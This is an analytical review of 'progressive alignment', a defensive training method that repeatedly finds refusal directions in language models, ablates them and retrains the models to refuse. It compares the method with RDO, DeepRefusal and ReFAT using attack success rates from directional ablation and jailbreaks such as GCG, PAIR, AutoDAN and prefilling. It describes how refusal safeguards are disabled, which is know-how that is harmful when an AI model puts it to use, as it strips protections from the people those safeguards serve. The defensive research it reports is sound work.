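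RDO's advantage is that it has smaller side effects, most clearly on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Removing the difference-in-means direction lowered Gemma2-2B's score from 55.8 to 47.8, while removing the RDO direction lowered it to 51.4. RDO did less damage to the TruthfulQA score on all seven models tested. Results on other benchmarks were mixed. On MMLU, ablation changed Llama3-8B's score by 2.6 points with difference-in-means and 0.1 with RDO, but it changed Gemma2-2B's score by 0.3 points with difference-in-means and 1.2 with RDO.

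Coalson and Hong tested how much this matters for training by running progressive alignment on Gemma2-2B with difference-in-means alone. Jailbreaks succeeded 0.9% of the time on average, about the same as with RDO, and compliance with benign requests stayed within about a point. But average accuracy on six tests of reading, common sense and science fell by 5.5%. So on this model, RDO wasn't needed for robustness, but it helped preserve general ability.

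Their tentative explanation is that difference-in-means directions overlap with ordinary concepts, which ablation disrupts. This is plausible because harmful and benign prompts differ in topic and tone as well as in harmfulness, and the difference in means includes all of these. RDO's retain term penalises a direction that includes anything that harmless replies depend on.

This explanation is incomplete, because progressive alignment ablates directions only on harmful prompts, and the accuracy tests run the finished model with nothing ablated. Any damage must therefore come from changes to the model's weights. Perhaps learning to refuse without some useful concepts requires larger weight changes, which interfere with other abilities. Measuring the retain loss of each difference-in-means direction would show whether the overlap exists, but the comparison covers one model and includes only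 accuracy scores.

RDO also has the practical advantage that its gradient search can work at any layer. Difference-in-means offers one candidate direction per layer and token position, and sometimes few of these are any good. On Qwen2.5-7B, Wollschläger and colleagues found only one that both induced refusal when added and had acceptably small side effects when removed.

### A filter that lets near-copies through

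Each round should remove something new. If the columns of $Q$ are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the earlier directions, the part of a candidate $\hat{r}$ outside that span is $\hat{r} - QQ^\top\hat{r}$. Coalson and Hong accept the candidate when

$$\lVert \hat{r} - QQ^\top \hat{r} \rVert > 10^{-5}$$

The candidate has length 1, and its new part only needs a length of 0.00001. Suppose the first direction is (1, 0) and the next candidate is (0.999999995, 0.0001). The angle between them is less than 0.006 degrees, and their cosine similarity is 0.999999995. The candidate still passes, because its new part has length 0.0001, ten times the threshold. Rounding a vector to bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in training, typically moves it by more than 0.001, so a rounded copy of an old direction would pass too.

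The filter guarantees linear independence, so the new direction adds a dimension to the span, but that dimension may have nothing to do with refusal. In the example, removing the span of both vectors removes (0, 1) completely, although (0, 1) contributed almost nothing to the candidate. If that small component came from rounding or an unfinished search, the round removes an arbitrary direction and the model has little new to learn.

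A threshold of 0.5 would require an angle of at least 30 degrees to the earlier span. But even a right angle wouldn't guarantee separate mechanisms. Wollschläger and colleagues found two perpendicular refusal directions in Gemma2-2B, and removing either one weakened the other in later layers.

The filter does little to stop near-copies, so whether they turn up depends on the search. Training in the previous round makes the search less likely to select one. Removing a near-copy has almost the same effect as removing the original, so if the model has learned to refuse without the original, the near-copy's ablation loss will be high. Another direction should have a lower loss, provided that the model still has one whose removal disables refusal.

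### Does recomputing the direction undermine training?

DeepRefusal, which removes one fixed direction at random layers and tokens, gives some reason to worry about searching again. In *Beyond Surface Alignment*, Xie and colleagues also trained a version that recomputed the direction during training, following ReFAT, and another that used a fixed but separate direction for each layer. The attack success rates on Llama3-8B, in per cent, were:

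| Direction removed in training | Original direction ablated | New direction ablated | Prefilling | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.6 | 77.7 | 3.0 | 50.0 |
| One, fixed | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| One per layer, fixed | 74.5 | 77.4 | 0.4 | 68.0 |
| Recomputed during training | 69.3 | 75.8 | 76.2 | 14.0 |

Recomputing the direction left the model nearly as vulnerable to ablation as one trained without ablation. It also lowered the model's conversation score on MT-Bench to 5.09, compared with 5.94 for the fixed direction. Yet progressive alignment, which also computes a new direction every round, resisted ablation well in Coalson and Hong's measurements.

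Noise in the estimated directions is an obvious possible cause. ReFAT estimates each direction from only 32 prompts of each kind. With $n$ prompts in each set, the expected squared error of a difference-in-means vector is $(v_H + v_B)/n$, where $v_H$ and $v_B$ are the total variances of the activations within the two sets. Suppose both variances are 400 and the true difference has length 10. The typical error then has length 5 with 32 prompts in each set and 2.5 with 128. If the estimate changes this much every few steps, training may remove a slightly different direction each time instead of consistently removing the true one.

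This can't be the whole explanation. Yu and colleagues used these same small samples, and ReFAT still made Llama3-8B much harder to attack by ablation. Fixed directions for each layer, which don't fluctuate, also did as badly as recomputed ones in the table above.

A mismatch between training and testing fits both results better. Yu and colleagues trained and tested ReFAT with a separate direction for each layer. Xie and colleagues tested their models by ablating one selected direction at every layer. If their recomputed version copied ReFAT's separate directions as well as its timing, then the two versions that failed were not trained against the attack used in the test, while the version with a single fixed direction was.

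The prefilling results suggest that something else also went wrong. All four versions were trained on harmful openings, yet the recomputed one lost most of the protection that this training gave the others. An unstable refusal direction doesn't readily explain this loss, because resisting prefilling is a separate skill. Until somebody repeats the run, its 75.8% is weak evidence against recomputation in general.

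Progressive alignment avoids both suspected problems. It ablates each direction at all layers and keeps the directions fixed for a whole pass through the data, so a round is more like training against a fixed direction than like ReFAT. The run that used only difference-in-means also computed a new direction every round, without any gradient descent, and jailbreaks still succeeded only 0.9% of the time. Recomputation therefore seems more likely to work because the directions stay fixed for longer, or because the method keeps removing the earlier ones, than because the search is optimized.

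But that comparison tested jailbreak prompts, while the 75.8% came from a test of ablation. A cleaner experiment would train DeepRefusal with one selected direction for all layers and vary only whether the direction changes every few steps, once per pass, or never.

The 0.2% figure may also overstate how secure the fixed direction is. When Coalson and Hong attacked DeepRefusal on Llama3-8B with their own requests and judge, ablation succeeded 16.0% of the time with difference-in-means and 37.5% with RDO. The same two attacks succeeded 0.0% and 17.0% of the time against progressive alignment.

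### What the search can find in later rounds

RDO's ablation term favors a direction whose removal alone disables refusal, but progressive alignment aims to produce a model with no such direction. Suppose either of two features, A and B, is enough for a refusal. Removing only one leaves refusal intact, so the ablation loss is high for both, and the term gives a search on the intact model no indication that either matters. If the search ran with A already removed, removing B would disable refusal, so B would have a clearly lower ablation loss.

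In Coalson and Hong's pseudocode, the search takes only the current model as input, and they don't describe removing earlier directions while it runs. This search works well if training has moved refusal from A to B, as DeepRefusal appears to have partly done on Llama2-7B, because B is then a single point of failure, but it works poorly if training has made A and B redundant.

The other two terms can then determine which candidate the search selects. Suppose the ablation loss is 3.0 for every candidate because the model always refuses. A direction that does nothing might have an addition loss of 3.0 and a retain loss of 0, for a total of 3.0 + 0.2 × 3.0 = 3.6. A direction that triggers refusal when added, but which the model doesn't need, might have an addition loss of 0.5 and a total of 3.1, so the search would select it instead. This direction could be B, which would be useful to remove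 next. It could equally be A again, tilted just enough to pass the filter, particularly since the search starts from difference-in-means and A may still separate harmful prompts from benign ones.

Wollschläger and colleagues generated the harmful answers used as targets by ablating the difference-in-means direction and recording what the model wrote. A model that has learned to refuse under that ablation would write refusals instead, so later rounds need another source of harmful answers, such as the original model or a different attack.

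Some of Coalson and Hong's results are consistent with the search becoming less effective in later rounds. Attacks on their four finished models using newly computed difference-in-means and RDO directions succeeded only 2.5% of the time on average, so such a search had little left to find by the end. On Llama3-8B, the directions from rounds six to ten barely appeared in the model's activations on harmful prompts. Coalson and Hong suggest that the model had by then begun to refuse through nonlinear mechanisms, which a search for directions cannot capture. A search that no longer had enough signal and returned unimportant directions would produce much the same result.

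Wollschläger and colleagues faced a similar ambiguity when they searched ordinary models, without retraining, for one refusal direction after another. They required each direction to be independent of those before it, and the attack success rate fell as the list grew. They could not tell whether the models were running out of such directions or the search was getting harder. Results also varied so much between runs that they trained five candidates for each direction and kept the best. They also warned that optimizing every direction toward the same target replies might cause the search to miss distinct mechanisms.

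Running each search with the earlier directions already removed would make a failed search easier to interpret, since the failure would suggest that no single remaining direction carries refusal. It would also add little computing time. Coalson and Hong measured at most about 0.01 milliseconds of extra time per operation on a graphics card when removing ten directions instead of one.

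## Removing all earlier directions and retraining

Each round's search yields one refusal direction. The rest of the round removes that direction together with all the earlier ones and trains the model to refuse without any of them. Coalson and Hong repeat these steps for up to ten rounds:

1. Search the current model for a refusal direction and add it to the list $r_1, \dots, r_k$.
2. Compute an orthonormal basis for the list's span (perpendicular vectors of length 1) and store it as the columns of a matrix $Q$.
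3. Run the model on harmful prompts, replacing each activation $h$ with $h - QQ^\top h$ at every layer and token.
4. Run the model on benign prompts with nothing removed.
5. Update the weights so that the model refuses the harmful prompts in its ablated state and treats the benign ones as the original model would.
6. After one pass through the data, save the model and return to step 1.

Ablation happens only during training. The finished model runs with its activations untouched.

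### Removing a span

In step 3's formula, $Q^\top h$ gives the component of $h$ along each basis vector, and multiplying by $Q$ combines these components into the part of $h$ that lies in the span. With a single direction, $Q$ is $\hat{r}$ and the formula is ordinary ablation.

It might seem simpler to ablate the directions one after another, but that only works if they are perpendicular. Suppose the first two rounds find $r_1 = (1, 0, 0)$ and $r_2 = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$, and an activation is $h = (2, 1, 3)$. Removing $r_1$ and then $r_2$ gives

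$$
\begin{aligned}
(2, 1, 3) - 2\,(1, 0, 0) &= (0, 1, 3) \\
(0, 1, 3) - 0.8\,(0.6, 0.8, 0) &= (-0.48, 0.36, 3)
\end{aligned}
$$

The result again has a component of −0.48 along $r_1$, because subtracting a multiple of $r_2$ also shifts the activation along $r_1$. Each repetition of the two subtractions would shrink the remainder to 36% of its previous size, so it would never reach zero. Both entries of the remainder are fixed multiples of the second entry of $h$, so a later layer could amplify them and recover a signal that the subtractions were meant to remove.

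The basis avoids this. The first basis vector is $r_1$. Subtracting from $r_2$ its component along $r_1$ leaves (0, 0.8, 0), which becomes (0, 1, 0) when rescaled to length 1. The part of $h$ in the span is then (2, 1, 0), and removing it leaves (0, 0, 3). Coalson and Hong use QR decomposition, a standard routine, to do this for any number of directions. The order in which the search found the directions doesn't affect the result.

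Llama3-8B's activations have 4,096 dimensions, so removing ten directions eliminates only about 0.25% of the space and leaves the model plenty of room to represent refusal elsewhere.

Retraining may not have to move refusal very far, though. Each direction stays in the basis as the search first found it, while the weights keep changing. If training tilted an old feature 30 degrees out of the removed span, half of its strength would survive the ablation (the sine of 30 degrees is 0.5), and later layers could amplify what remained. A later search might find and remove the tilted version too, and training would then have to tilt the feature into another dimension. So a growing list of directions doesn't by itself show a growing number of mechanisms.

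### The two losses

The model is trained on a weighted sum of two losses:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\mathcal{L}_{\text{refuse}}(\theta) &= -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y) \in D_H}\big[\log f_\theta^{\,Q}(y \mid x)\big] \\
\mathcal{L}_{\text{benign}}(\theta) &= \mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y) \in D_B}\big[\text{KL}(f_{\theta_0},\, f_\theta)\big] \\
\mathcal{L}(\theta) &= \mathcal{L}_{\text{refuse}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{benign}}(\theta)
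\end{aligned}
$$

$D_H$ contains 5,000 harmful prompts with refusals, and $f_\theta^{\,Q}$ is the model with the whole span removed. The first loss is low when this ablated model gives the refusals a high probability. $D_B$ contains 4,700 benign prompts with replies, and $\theta_0$ is the original model's weights. The second loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original model's next-token probabilities and the current model's, with nothing ablated. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much preserving benign behaviour matters relative to learning to refuse.

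Neither loss covers harmful prompts without ablation, which is how the finished model will receive them. ReFAT, by contrast, leaves its harmful prompts unablated half the time. In principle, progressive alignment could weaken the model's usual way of refusing while building new ones, since nothing in training rewards keeping the original. This doesn't seem to have happened, as none of the five main models gave a harmful answer to a plain harmful request after training.

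Coalson and Hong varied the benign-loss weight $\lambda$ from 0 to 2 on Gemma2-2B. With no benign loss, the model complied with only 40.8% of benign requests, and jailbreaks succeeded 0.1% of the time. At $\lambda = 2$, it complied with 94.5% of benign requests, and jailbreaks succeeded 1.8% of the time. Most of the change came below $\lambda = 1$, the value they then used for every model. General accuracy rose only from 60.0% to 60.5%, so on this model the benign loss mainly prevents over-refusal.

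Other researchers have seen similar results when training on refusals alone. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) taught Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation. When trained without benign data, their strongest version refused 74% of XSTest's safe prompts, up from 2%.

Most of the benign prompts come from Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions. The rest come from XSTest, which has 250 safe prompts. Coalson and Hong hold out 50 of these for testing, so XSTest can supply at most 200 of the 4,700. Those few may matter a good deal. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) traces over-refusal to harmless elements of harmful prompts that a model learns to treat as cues to refuse. Generic instructions seldom contain these elements, so they do little to correct the mistake. In the paper's experiments, training on 248 benign examples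 built around such elements led to less over-refusal than training on about 22,000 examples from Alpaca.

The 50 XSTest prompts used for testing are new to the model, but they resemble the training prompts, which come from the same benchmark. Compliance on them may therefore overstate how well the model handles harmless requests that sound alarming in other ways.

### Replies in the model's own words

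The model normally writes the replies in both sets itself, before training. To test whether this matters, Coalson and Hong also trained Gemma2-2B on replies from other sources. Llama3-8B wrote the refusals and the XSTest answers, and the Alpaca answers came with the dataset. Training on Gemma2-2B's own replies gave a 46.8% lower attack success rate and 5.6% higher compliance than training on these replies, with similar general accuracy.

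They suggest that borrowed replies teach the model incidental features such as another model's style. This makes sense for both losses. If a refusal uses unfamiliar wording, the model can lower the first loss partly by imitating that wording, which has nothing to do with recognising harm. The second loss compares probabilities token by token along a given reply. The model is likely to produce similar text again if it wrote the reply itself, but would rarely produce the text of a borrowed reply.

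The 46.8% figure overstates how much borrowed replies improved robustness. Attack success was already between 1% and 2% with the model's own replies, so borrowed replies improved robustness by only about 1 to 1.5 percentage points, in a single comparison on one model.

There is better evidence that training on a model's own replies reduces side effects. López-Ávila and colleagues also trained the model to refuse harmful prompts and penalized KL divergence from the original model on benign ones. When they replaced another model's benign answers with Qwen3-8B's own, wrongful refusals on XSTest fell from 15.2% to 5.2%, though they caution that the two datasets were not perfectly matched. Harmful answers became slightly more common.

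Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, found a much larger effect on ability. Training s1.1-7B, a model that reasons at length before answering, on short refusals from an outside dataset lowered its average score on four reasoning tests from 57.8% to 18.5%. When the model first rewrote the training text in its own words, the score fell only to 48.7%, but the share of safe responses was 96.3% instead of 99.5%. With a second dataset, rewriting raised the reasoning score by only 3.4 points but cut harmful responses on one safety test from 17.1% to 4.8%.

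The effect on safety was mixed, and safety fell slightly in at least one comparison in each study. So the benefit to helpfulness or ability has independent support, while the evidence for better jailbreak resistance comes mainly from the Gemma2-2B comparison. Coalson and Hong saw no such drop in general accuracy with borrowed replies, perhaps because their benign training loss already kept the model close to its original behaviour.

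A model's own replies are also a poor training target when it already behaves badly. Llama2-7B refuses many XSTest prompts before any extra training, and matching its original probabilities would preserve those refusals. For this model, Coalson and Hong replaced the KL loss with ordinary training on written answers. Llama3-8B generated the answers to the XSTest prompts, while Llama2-7B still generated its own for Alpaca.

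### What repeated removal adds

Coalson and Hong tested the main design choices on Gemma2-2B and averaged the results over the four jailbreaks that worked best on that model before training. These were GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN and HumanJailbreaks. AutoDAN evolves hand-written jailbreak templates using a genetic search, and HumanJailbreaks is a set of templates that people had shared online.

Average attack success fell from 54.8% before training to 1.2% by the seventh round. Much of the improvement came by the fourth or fifth round, and compliance and general accuracy stayed stable throughout. Coalson and Hong still set the limit at ten rounds for all models.

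This curve can't show that the additional directions caused the improvement, because each round also gives the model another pass through the training data. A more useful comparison is with single-feature ablation, which runs the same loop but removes only the newest direction. As with ReFAT, a model could then alternate between two features, using whichever one is not currently removed. Multi-feature ablation removes both, so the model needs another way to refuse.

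Multi-feature ablation gave about a fifth of the single-feature version's attack success rate, with compliance and accuracy within about 3%. That puts the single-feature rate at roughly 6% to 8%, so most of the fall from 54.8% happened without keeping earlier directions removed. This suggests that repeated training against a changing direction produced much of the improvement. Cumulative removal accounts for the last several points, which matter for a safety method because they are most of the attacks that were still getting through. Coalson and Hong attribute this remaining gap to the single-feature version concentrating refusal in fewer features, because it can reuse old ones.

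The experiments don't include a version of progressive alignment without ablation. Augmented refusal training, which adds harmful openings followed by refusals but never changes the activations, had an average attack success rate of 3.4% on the same model and the same four attacks, lower than the single-feature version's rate. However, compliance on XSTest fell to 40%, and general accuracy dropped from 61.2% to 45.5%. Because the data and losses also differ, this comparison can't establish how much ablation contributes. Running progressive alignment for ten passes with the same replies and the same benign loss, but with $Q$ left empty, would establish this.

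### Low-rank training

Full fine-tuning changes every weight in the model. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes each weight matrix $W$ and trains a small correction to it:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA$$

If $W$ is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With rank $r = 128$, $B$ is a 4,096 × 128 matrix and $A$ is a 128 × 4,096 matrix, so together they contain about one million. The constant $\alpha$ scales the correction.

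Coalson and Hong added such corrections to all the linear layers, with $r = 128$ and $\alpha = 32$, which made the trainable parameters about 5% of the model's total. On Llama3-8B and Gemma2-9B, attack success and general accuracy stayed within about 0.6 percentage points of full fine-tuning. Compliance with benign requests rose from 95.2% to 97.2% on Llama3-8B and from 86.1% to 94.4% on Gemma2-9B.

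Coalson and Hong suggest that training fewer parameters may limit side effects. The gain on Llama3-8B is too small to be strong evidence of this. Compliance here is the average of the Alpaca and XSTest rates, so each of the 50 XSTest prompts moves it by one point, and two more answers would account for the gain. The gain on Gemma2-9B is more convincing, though it too comes from one run. LoRA also made it practical to train Qwen2.5-14B, the largest model in the main comparison, which they did not fully fine-tune.

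The low-rank result shows that the new refusal behaviour doesn't require rewriting the whole network. It is weak evidence of how many refusal mechanisms the model has gained, because a rank-128 correction could write along ten new directions or just one.

### Choosing a round and counting the cost

Training saves a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, after each round, and the last one isn't necessarily the best. Coalson and Hong test every checkpoint on 50 harmful prompts that they keep out of the final evaluation. They try these prompts unmodified and with five of their six jailbreaks, omitting GCG because it is slow, and keep the checkpoint with the lowest average attack success. They optimize the jailbreak prompts for this step against the original model, not separately against each checkpoint.

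This selection gives the method some advantage in the final comparison, which uses different prompts but five of the same six kinds of attack. Coalson and Hong used the competing defences as released or trained them with the recommended settings. The advantage is probably small where the later checkpoints all have attack success rates of a few per cent or less. The rule also doesn't take compliance into account, so it could select a checkpoint that refuses more requests of every kind.

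Progressive alignment needs about two forward and two backward passes for each weight update. Ordinary refusal training and DeepRefusal need one of each, and latent adversarial training needs eleven. Progressive alignment needs the second pair because the code processes harmful and benign batches separately, as only the harmful ones undergo ablation. Coalson and Hong think that mixing the two in one batch would reduce the number to about one of each. The KL loss also requires the original model's probabilities. Unless the developer stores them, computing them takes another forward pass, which the count doesn't appear to include.

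Total compute depends on the number of rounds as well as the compute per update. Ten rounds on 9,700 examples amount to 97,000 training examples, plus a search for a new direction in each round. This is still much less compute than the attacks used to test the models required. Of the project's about 5,200 GPU hours, training took roughly 6% and writing jailbreaks took 80%.

A developer could shorten the process in three ways. Using a quarter of the training data on Gemma2-2B raised the average success rate over all six jailbreaks from 1.1% to 2.2%, compared with 40.9% for the original model, and left compliance almost unchanged. Stopping after six or seven rounds would save about a third of the time, and LoRA is about 25% faster than full fine-tuning. Coalson and Hong estimate that combining all three would make the process about eight times faster. They measured each saving separately, though,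 and a smaller dataset might well need more rounds.

### Iterative nullspace projection

The idea of finding a direction, removing it and searching again is older than research on refusal. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative nullspace projection to remove an attribute such as gender from the vectors that represent words or documents. They train a linear classifier to predict the attribute, remove the direction it uses, and train another classifier on what is left. If the classifier's direction is $w$, with length 1, the removal is

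$$x' = (I - ww^\top)\,x$$

This projects $x$ onto the classifier's nullspace, the set of vectors with no component along $w$, which the classifier therefore cannot tell apart. The loop stops when no new linear classifier can do better than guessing the most common label.

Each search here runs on vectors from which the earlier directions have already been removed. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that, under standard training conditions, the new direction is then perpendicular to all the earlier ones. This is because gradient descent starting from zero builds the classifier by adding up multiples of its training vectors, which have no component along the old directions. Since the directions are perpendicular, removing them one after another removes their whole span. Progressive alignment searches the current model with nothing ablated, so its directions may overlap, and it needs the basis $Q$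 to get the same result. In practice, Ravfogel and colleagues also computed the joint removal directly, because rounding errors build up over many multiplications.

In a test on word vectors labelled as male-biased, female-biased or neutral, a linear classifier could at first tell male-biased from female-biased words perfectly. After 35 rounds of removal its accuracy was 49.3%, but a small neural network could still recover gender 85.0% of the time, so the vectors still contained gender information that a linear classifier could not use.

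The method needs many rounds partly because of how it picks its directions. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) points out that the usual classifier, a support vector machine, sets its boundary by the points closest to the other group, so removing its direction can leave most of the two groups well separated. *LEACE* (2023) proves that linear classifiers can do no better than a constant guess if and only if all the groups have the same average vector. With two groups, removing the difference between their averages is therefore enough. In a test with 18 parts of speech, the *LEACE* method removed 17 dimensions, whereas 20 rounds of iterative nullspace projection removed 360 and still left some of the information.

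If a developer ablates the difference-in-means direction at the layer and token where they computed it, the harmful and benign averages there become equal. Computing the difference again on the same prompts then gives zero, even if the model has other ways of refusing. To find further directions, the developer has to use another layer or token, try a different kind of search, or retrain the model.

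Iterative nullspace projection does include a little retraining, but its purpose is to help a classifier work without the removed information. In one experiment, Ravfogel and colleagues predicted people's professions from short biographies, using vectors from the language model BERT. After removing gender information, they froze the network and refitted only its last layer. Accuracy fell from 80.9% to 75.2%, and the average gap between men and women in how often the classifier recognised their profession roughly halved. Because the rest of the network was frozen, it could not learn to represent gender in a new way, and the method would have failed if it had.

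Progressive alignment trains the network to restore the behaviour that the removed directions supported. It can also remove directions at every layer, which is difficult with iterative nullspace projection. According to *LEACE*, applying iterative nullspace projection to several layers of a transformer turns its output into gibberish, because each layer loses so many dimensions. Progressive alignment removes at most ten, and the model is trained to write coherent refusals with those dimensions removed.

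*LEACE* leaves open whether a network trained with a concept removed would learn to encode it in a completely nonlinear way. Such an encoding would undermine an attempt to erase gender, but it would be a partial success for progressive alignment because the model would still refuse. However, the next round searches only for directions, so it could not find the nonlinear mechanism or force the model to build a backup for it.

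## Whether the rebuilt mechanisms are independent

Ten rounds of progressive alignment produce a list of ten refusal directions. Coalson and Hong conclude that their trained models have multiple "causally independent refusal directions that prompt-based jailbreaks cannot suppress simultaneously". Their tests support part of this conclusion. A trained Llama3-8B still refuses with all ten directions removed, but this doesn't show that each direction is a working refusal mechanism on its own.

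### What independence can mean

The method's filter guarantees that the directions are linearly independent, meaning none of them is a linear combination of the others. But linearly independent directions can still depend on each other inside the model, or affect refusal through the same later layers.

Wollschläger and colleagues proposed a stricter standard, representational independence. Two directions $a$ and $b$ meet it if ablating either one leaves the other as strongly present in the model's activations as before. With $h^{(l)}$ for the activation at layer $l$ and $h^{(l)}_{-b}$ for the same activation when the model runs with $b$ ablated, the condition at every layer is

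$$\cos\big(h^{(l)}, a\big) = \cos\big(h^{(l)}_{-b}, a\big) \quad\text{and}\quad \cos\big(h^{(l)}, b\big) = \cos\big(h^{(l)}_{-a}, b\big)$$

A right angle between directions $a$ and $b$ doesn't guarantee this. Subtracting an activation's component along $b$ leaves its component along a perpendicular $a$ unchanged at that layer, but what later layers write along $a$ may depend on the component along $b$. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore added a penalty to RDO for any change in these cosines. On Gemma2-2B, this search found a refusal direction whose ablation barely affected the difference-in-means direction, and vice versa.

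Representational independence concerns how strongly a direction is present, not its effect on refusal. A fail-closed model needs sufficiency, meaning that any one mechanism can produce a refusal without the others. Suppose a model refuses when the contributions of its refusal directions total at least 1.0. If five directions contribute 0.3 each, the total is 1.5. The model still refuses after losing one, which leaves 1.2, but complies after losing two, which leaves 0.9. If each direction contributes 1.0, the model still refuses after losing any four. The directions could be representationally independent in both cases.

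A model can also fail closed without representational independence. If a backup direction becomes active only when the main one is removed, the model would still refuse, but the two directions would not be representationally independent because removing the main one changes the backup.

Results from an ordinary Gemma2-2B show the difference between the two standards. When Wollschläger and colleagues ablated several representationally independent directions together, attack success rose with each added direction, and with four or more it exceeded the rate from ablating the difference-in-means direction. If any one of these directions had been sufficient to produce refusal, attack success would have stayed low until the last was ablated. They behaved more like the contributions of 0.3, each adding separately to a shared total.

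### Adding and removing the ten directions

Coalson and Hong ran two kinds of test on Llama3-8B. They first kept only the part of each direction that was orthogonal to all the earlier ones, so that overlap with an earlier direction couldn't account for its effect.

In the addition test, they added one direction at a time to the trained model's activations on 200 benign prompts from Alpaca. With no direction added, the model answers about 98% of such prompts. Five of the ten directions reduced compliance to below 80%, and three to below 10%.

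In the removal test, the researchers ablated the first direction, then the first two, and so on, while the model processed 200 harmful prompts. Attack success rose from 0% to only 1% with all ten removed. For the single-feature variant, which removes only the newest direction in each round of training, attack success rose from 0% to 97%.

The addition test hardly distinguished these two models. Five of the single-feature variant's directions also pushed compliance below 80%, and one pushed it below 10%. So a model can have several directions that trigger refusal when added and still lose nearly all its refusals when those directions are removed.

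Coalson and Hong chose Llama3-8B for these tests because it had the lowest attack success rate of their models. For two Gemma models they repeated the addition test, but reported no removal test. They also counted the directions that were significantly more active on harmful prompts than on benign ones:

| Directions that | Llama3-8B | Gemma2-2B | Gemma2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| push compliance below 80% | 5 | 6 | 4 |
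| push compliance below 50% | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| push compliance below 10% | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| are more active on harmful prompts | 8 | 8 | 7 |

Each number is out of ten directions. These measurements come from the finished models, so at least some directions still influence refusal after further rounds of weight updates, even though each round could have erased what earlier rounds had built.

Only two or three directions per model cause near-total refusal, though. The first row counts a direction even if it makes the model refuse only one harmless request in four. The last row's criterion is even easier to meet. Harmful and benign prompts differ in many ways, so with enough prompts even a random direction will often show a small but statistically significant gap between them, and the gap will be positive about half the time. Running the same count on random directions would show how far seven or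 eight out of ten exceeds chance.

### Ordinary models also have many refusal directions

Models without this training also pass the addition test. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed 11 difference-in-means directions from different kinds of requests that models decline. These included harmful requests, such as those for hate speech or help with crimes, as well as questions with missing information, requests beyond the model's abilities, and questions that treat the model as a person. On Gemma2-9B, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly perpendicular.

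Each of the 11 directions, when added to Gemma2-9B, had almost the same effect on how often the model refused. The test set was built so that the unmodified model refused half of the prompts. With any one direction added, the model refused 92% to 100% of the requests it should refuse and 93% to 100% of the harmless ones. The directions differed mostly in the style of refusal they produced. The direction from incomplete questions produced terse expressions of confusion, while those from harmful requests produced moral judgments or safety warnings.

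To find out why, Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, networks that break an activation down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They found a small core of features common to the different kinds of refusal, plus many features specific to a style or subject. Each of the 11 directions seems to be a different mixture of these core features and others.

A core shared by the refusal directions could produce the results of the addition test on Llama3-8B even though Coalson and Hong removed the overlap between directions. Suppose the core is (1, 0, 0) and two styles of refusal are (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). One direction mixes the core with the first style and is proportional to (1, 1, 0). Another mixes it with the second style and is proportional to (1, 0, 1), so the two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.5. The part of the second direction perpendicular to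 the first is proportional to (0.5, −0.5, 1), which has a component of 0.41 along the core when scaled to length 1. Adding enough of either the first direction or this perpendicular part could therefore trigger refusal through the core.

In Joad and colleagues' tests, ablating directions one at a time also made refusal look more redundant than it was. On Gemma2-9B, ablating any one of the 11 directions reversed at most 14.1% of the model's refusals of harmful prompts, but ablating a single direction estimated from a mixture of all 11 kinds of request reversed 81.1%. So this ordinary model had a single point of failure, even though each of the 11 directions triggered refusal and the model kept most of its refusals when any one was ablated. The contrast was smaller on Llama3-8B, at 39.1% for the most damaging single category and 69.5% for the mixture, and smaller again on Qwen-7B. Each direction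 was estimated from only 32 prompts of each type, so noise may explain some of the weaker effects.

Wollschläger and colleagues found even more directions in ordinary models. They searched for refusal cones, which contain every combination of a few perpendicular basis vectors with non-negative weights. In all the models they tested, they found cones of up to five dimensions in which sampled directions generally affected refusal, although some directions in the larger cones had little effect. The infinitely many directions in a cone don't make refusal redundant. Removing one well-chosen direction was often enough to get a harmful answer, whereas removing one of several redundant mechanisms would have little effect.

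*Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (Winninger, 2026) found that some larger reasoning models already spread refusal over several directions. Finding several directions after progressive alignment is therefore not enough to show that the training created independent mechanisms.

### Why surviving all ten removals proves less than it seems

The removal test largely repeats the training. In round ten, the model is trained to refuse with all ten directions removed, and the test removes the same ten. Because the test uses new prompts, it does show that this ability carries over to requests outside the training data, but it doesn't show whether the model would still refuse under an ablation that wasn't used in training.

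The single-feature variant, by contrast, was never trained with more than one direction removed, and this difference in training must explain part of the gap between 1% and 97%. The result is still a useful check that the training objective worked, since the model might have failed to learn to refuse with multiple directions removed, or learned to do so only for prompts resembling the training set.

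The result also weakens the case that the ten directions themselves are redundant. Coalson and Hong interpret low attack success after the first few removals as a sign that the remaining directions can still enforce refusal. But the model refuses nearly every test prompt even with all ten removed, so some mechanism outside the ten must be sufficient for those refusals. That mechanism could also explain the refusals at every earlier step, whether or not any of the ten contributed.

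Two hypothetical models make this clearer. Both refuse when their contributions total at least 1.0:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution of each of the ten directions | 1.0 | 0.05 |
| Contribution of the fallback outside them | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Total with nothing removed | 11.0 | 1.5 |
| Total with all ten removed | 1.0 (refuses) | 1.0 (refuses) |
| Total with only one of the ten remaining | 1.0 (refuses) | 0.05 (complies) |

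Model A has eleven sufficient mechanisms, and Model B has one. Both refuse at every step of the removal test, so the test doesn't distinguish them. But an attack on Model B's fallback alone would leave a total of only 0.5, so Model B would fail open.

The trained Llama3-8B probably lies between the two. Three of its directions cause near-total refusal when added, so their contributions are probably larger than those in Model B, unless the test added them at far greater strength than the model normally uses. But ablating one new direction, estimated by RDO on the finished model, raised attack success to 17%, while ablating the ten old directions together raised it to 1%, so the fallback seems to depend partly on a direction that the ten don't cover.

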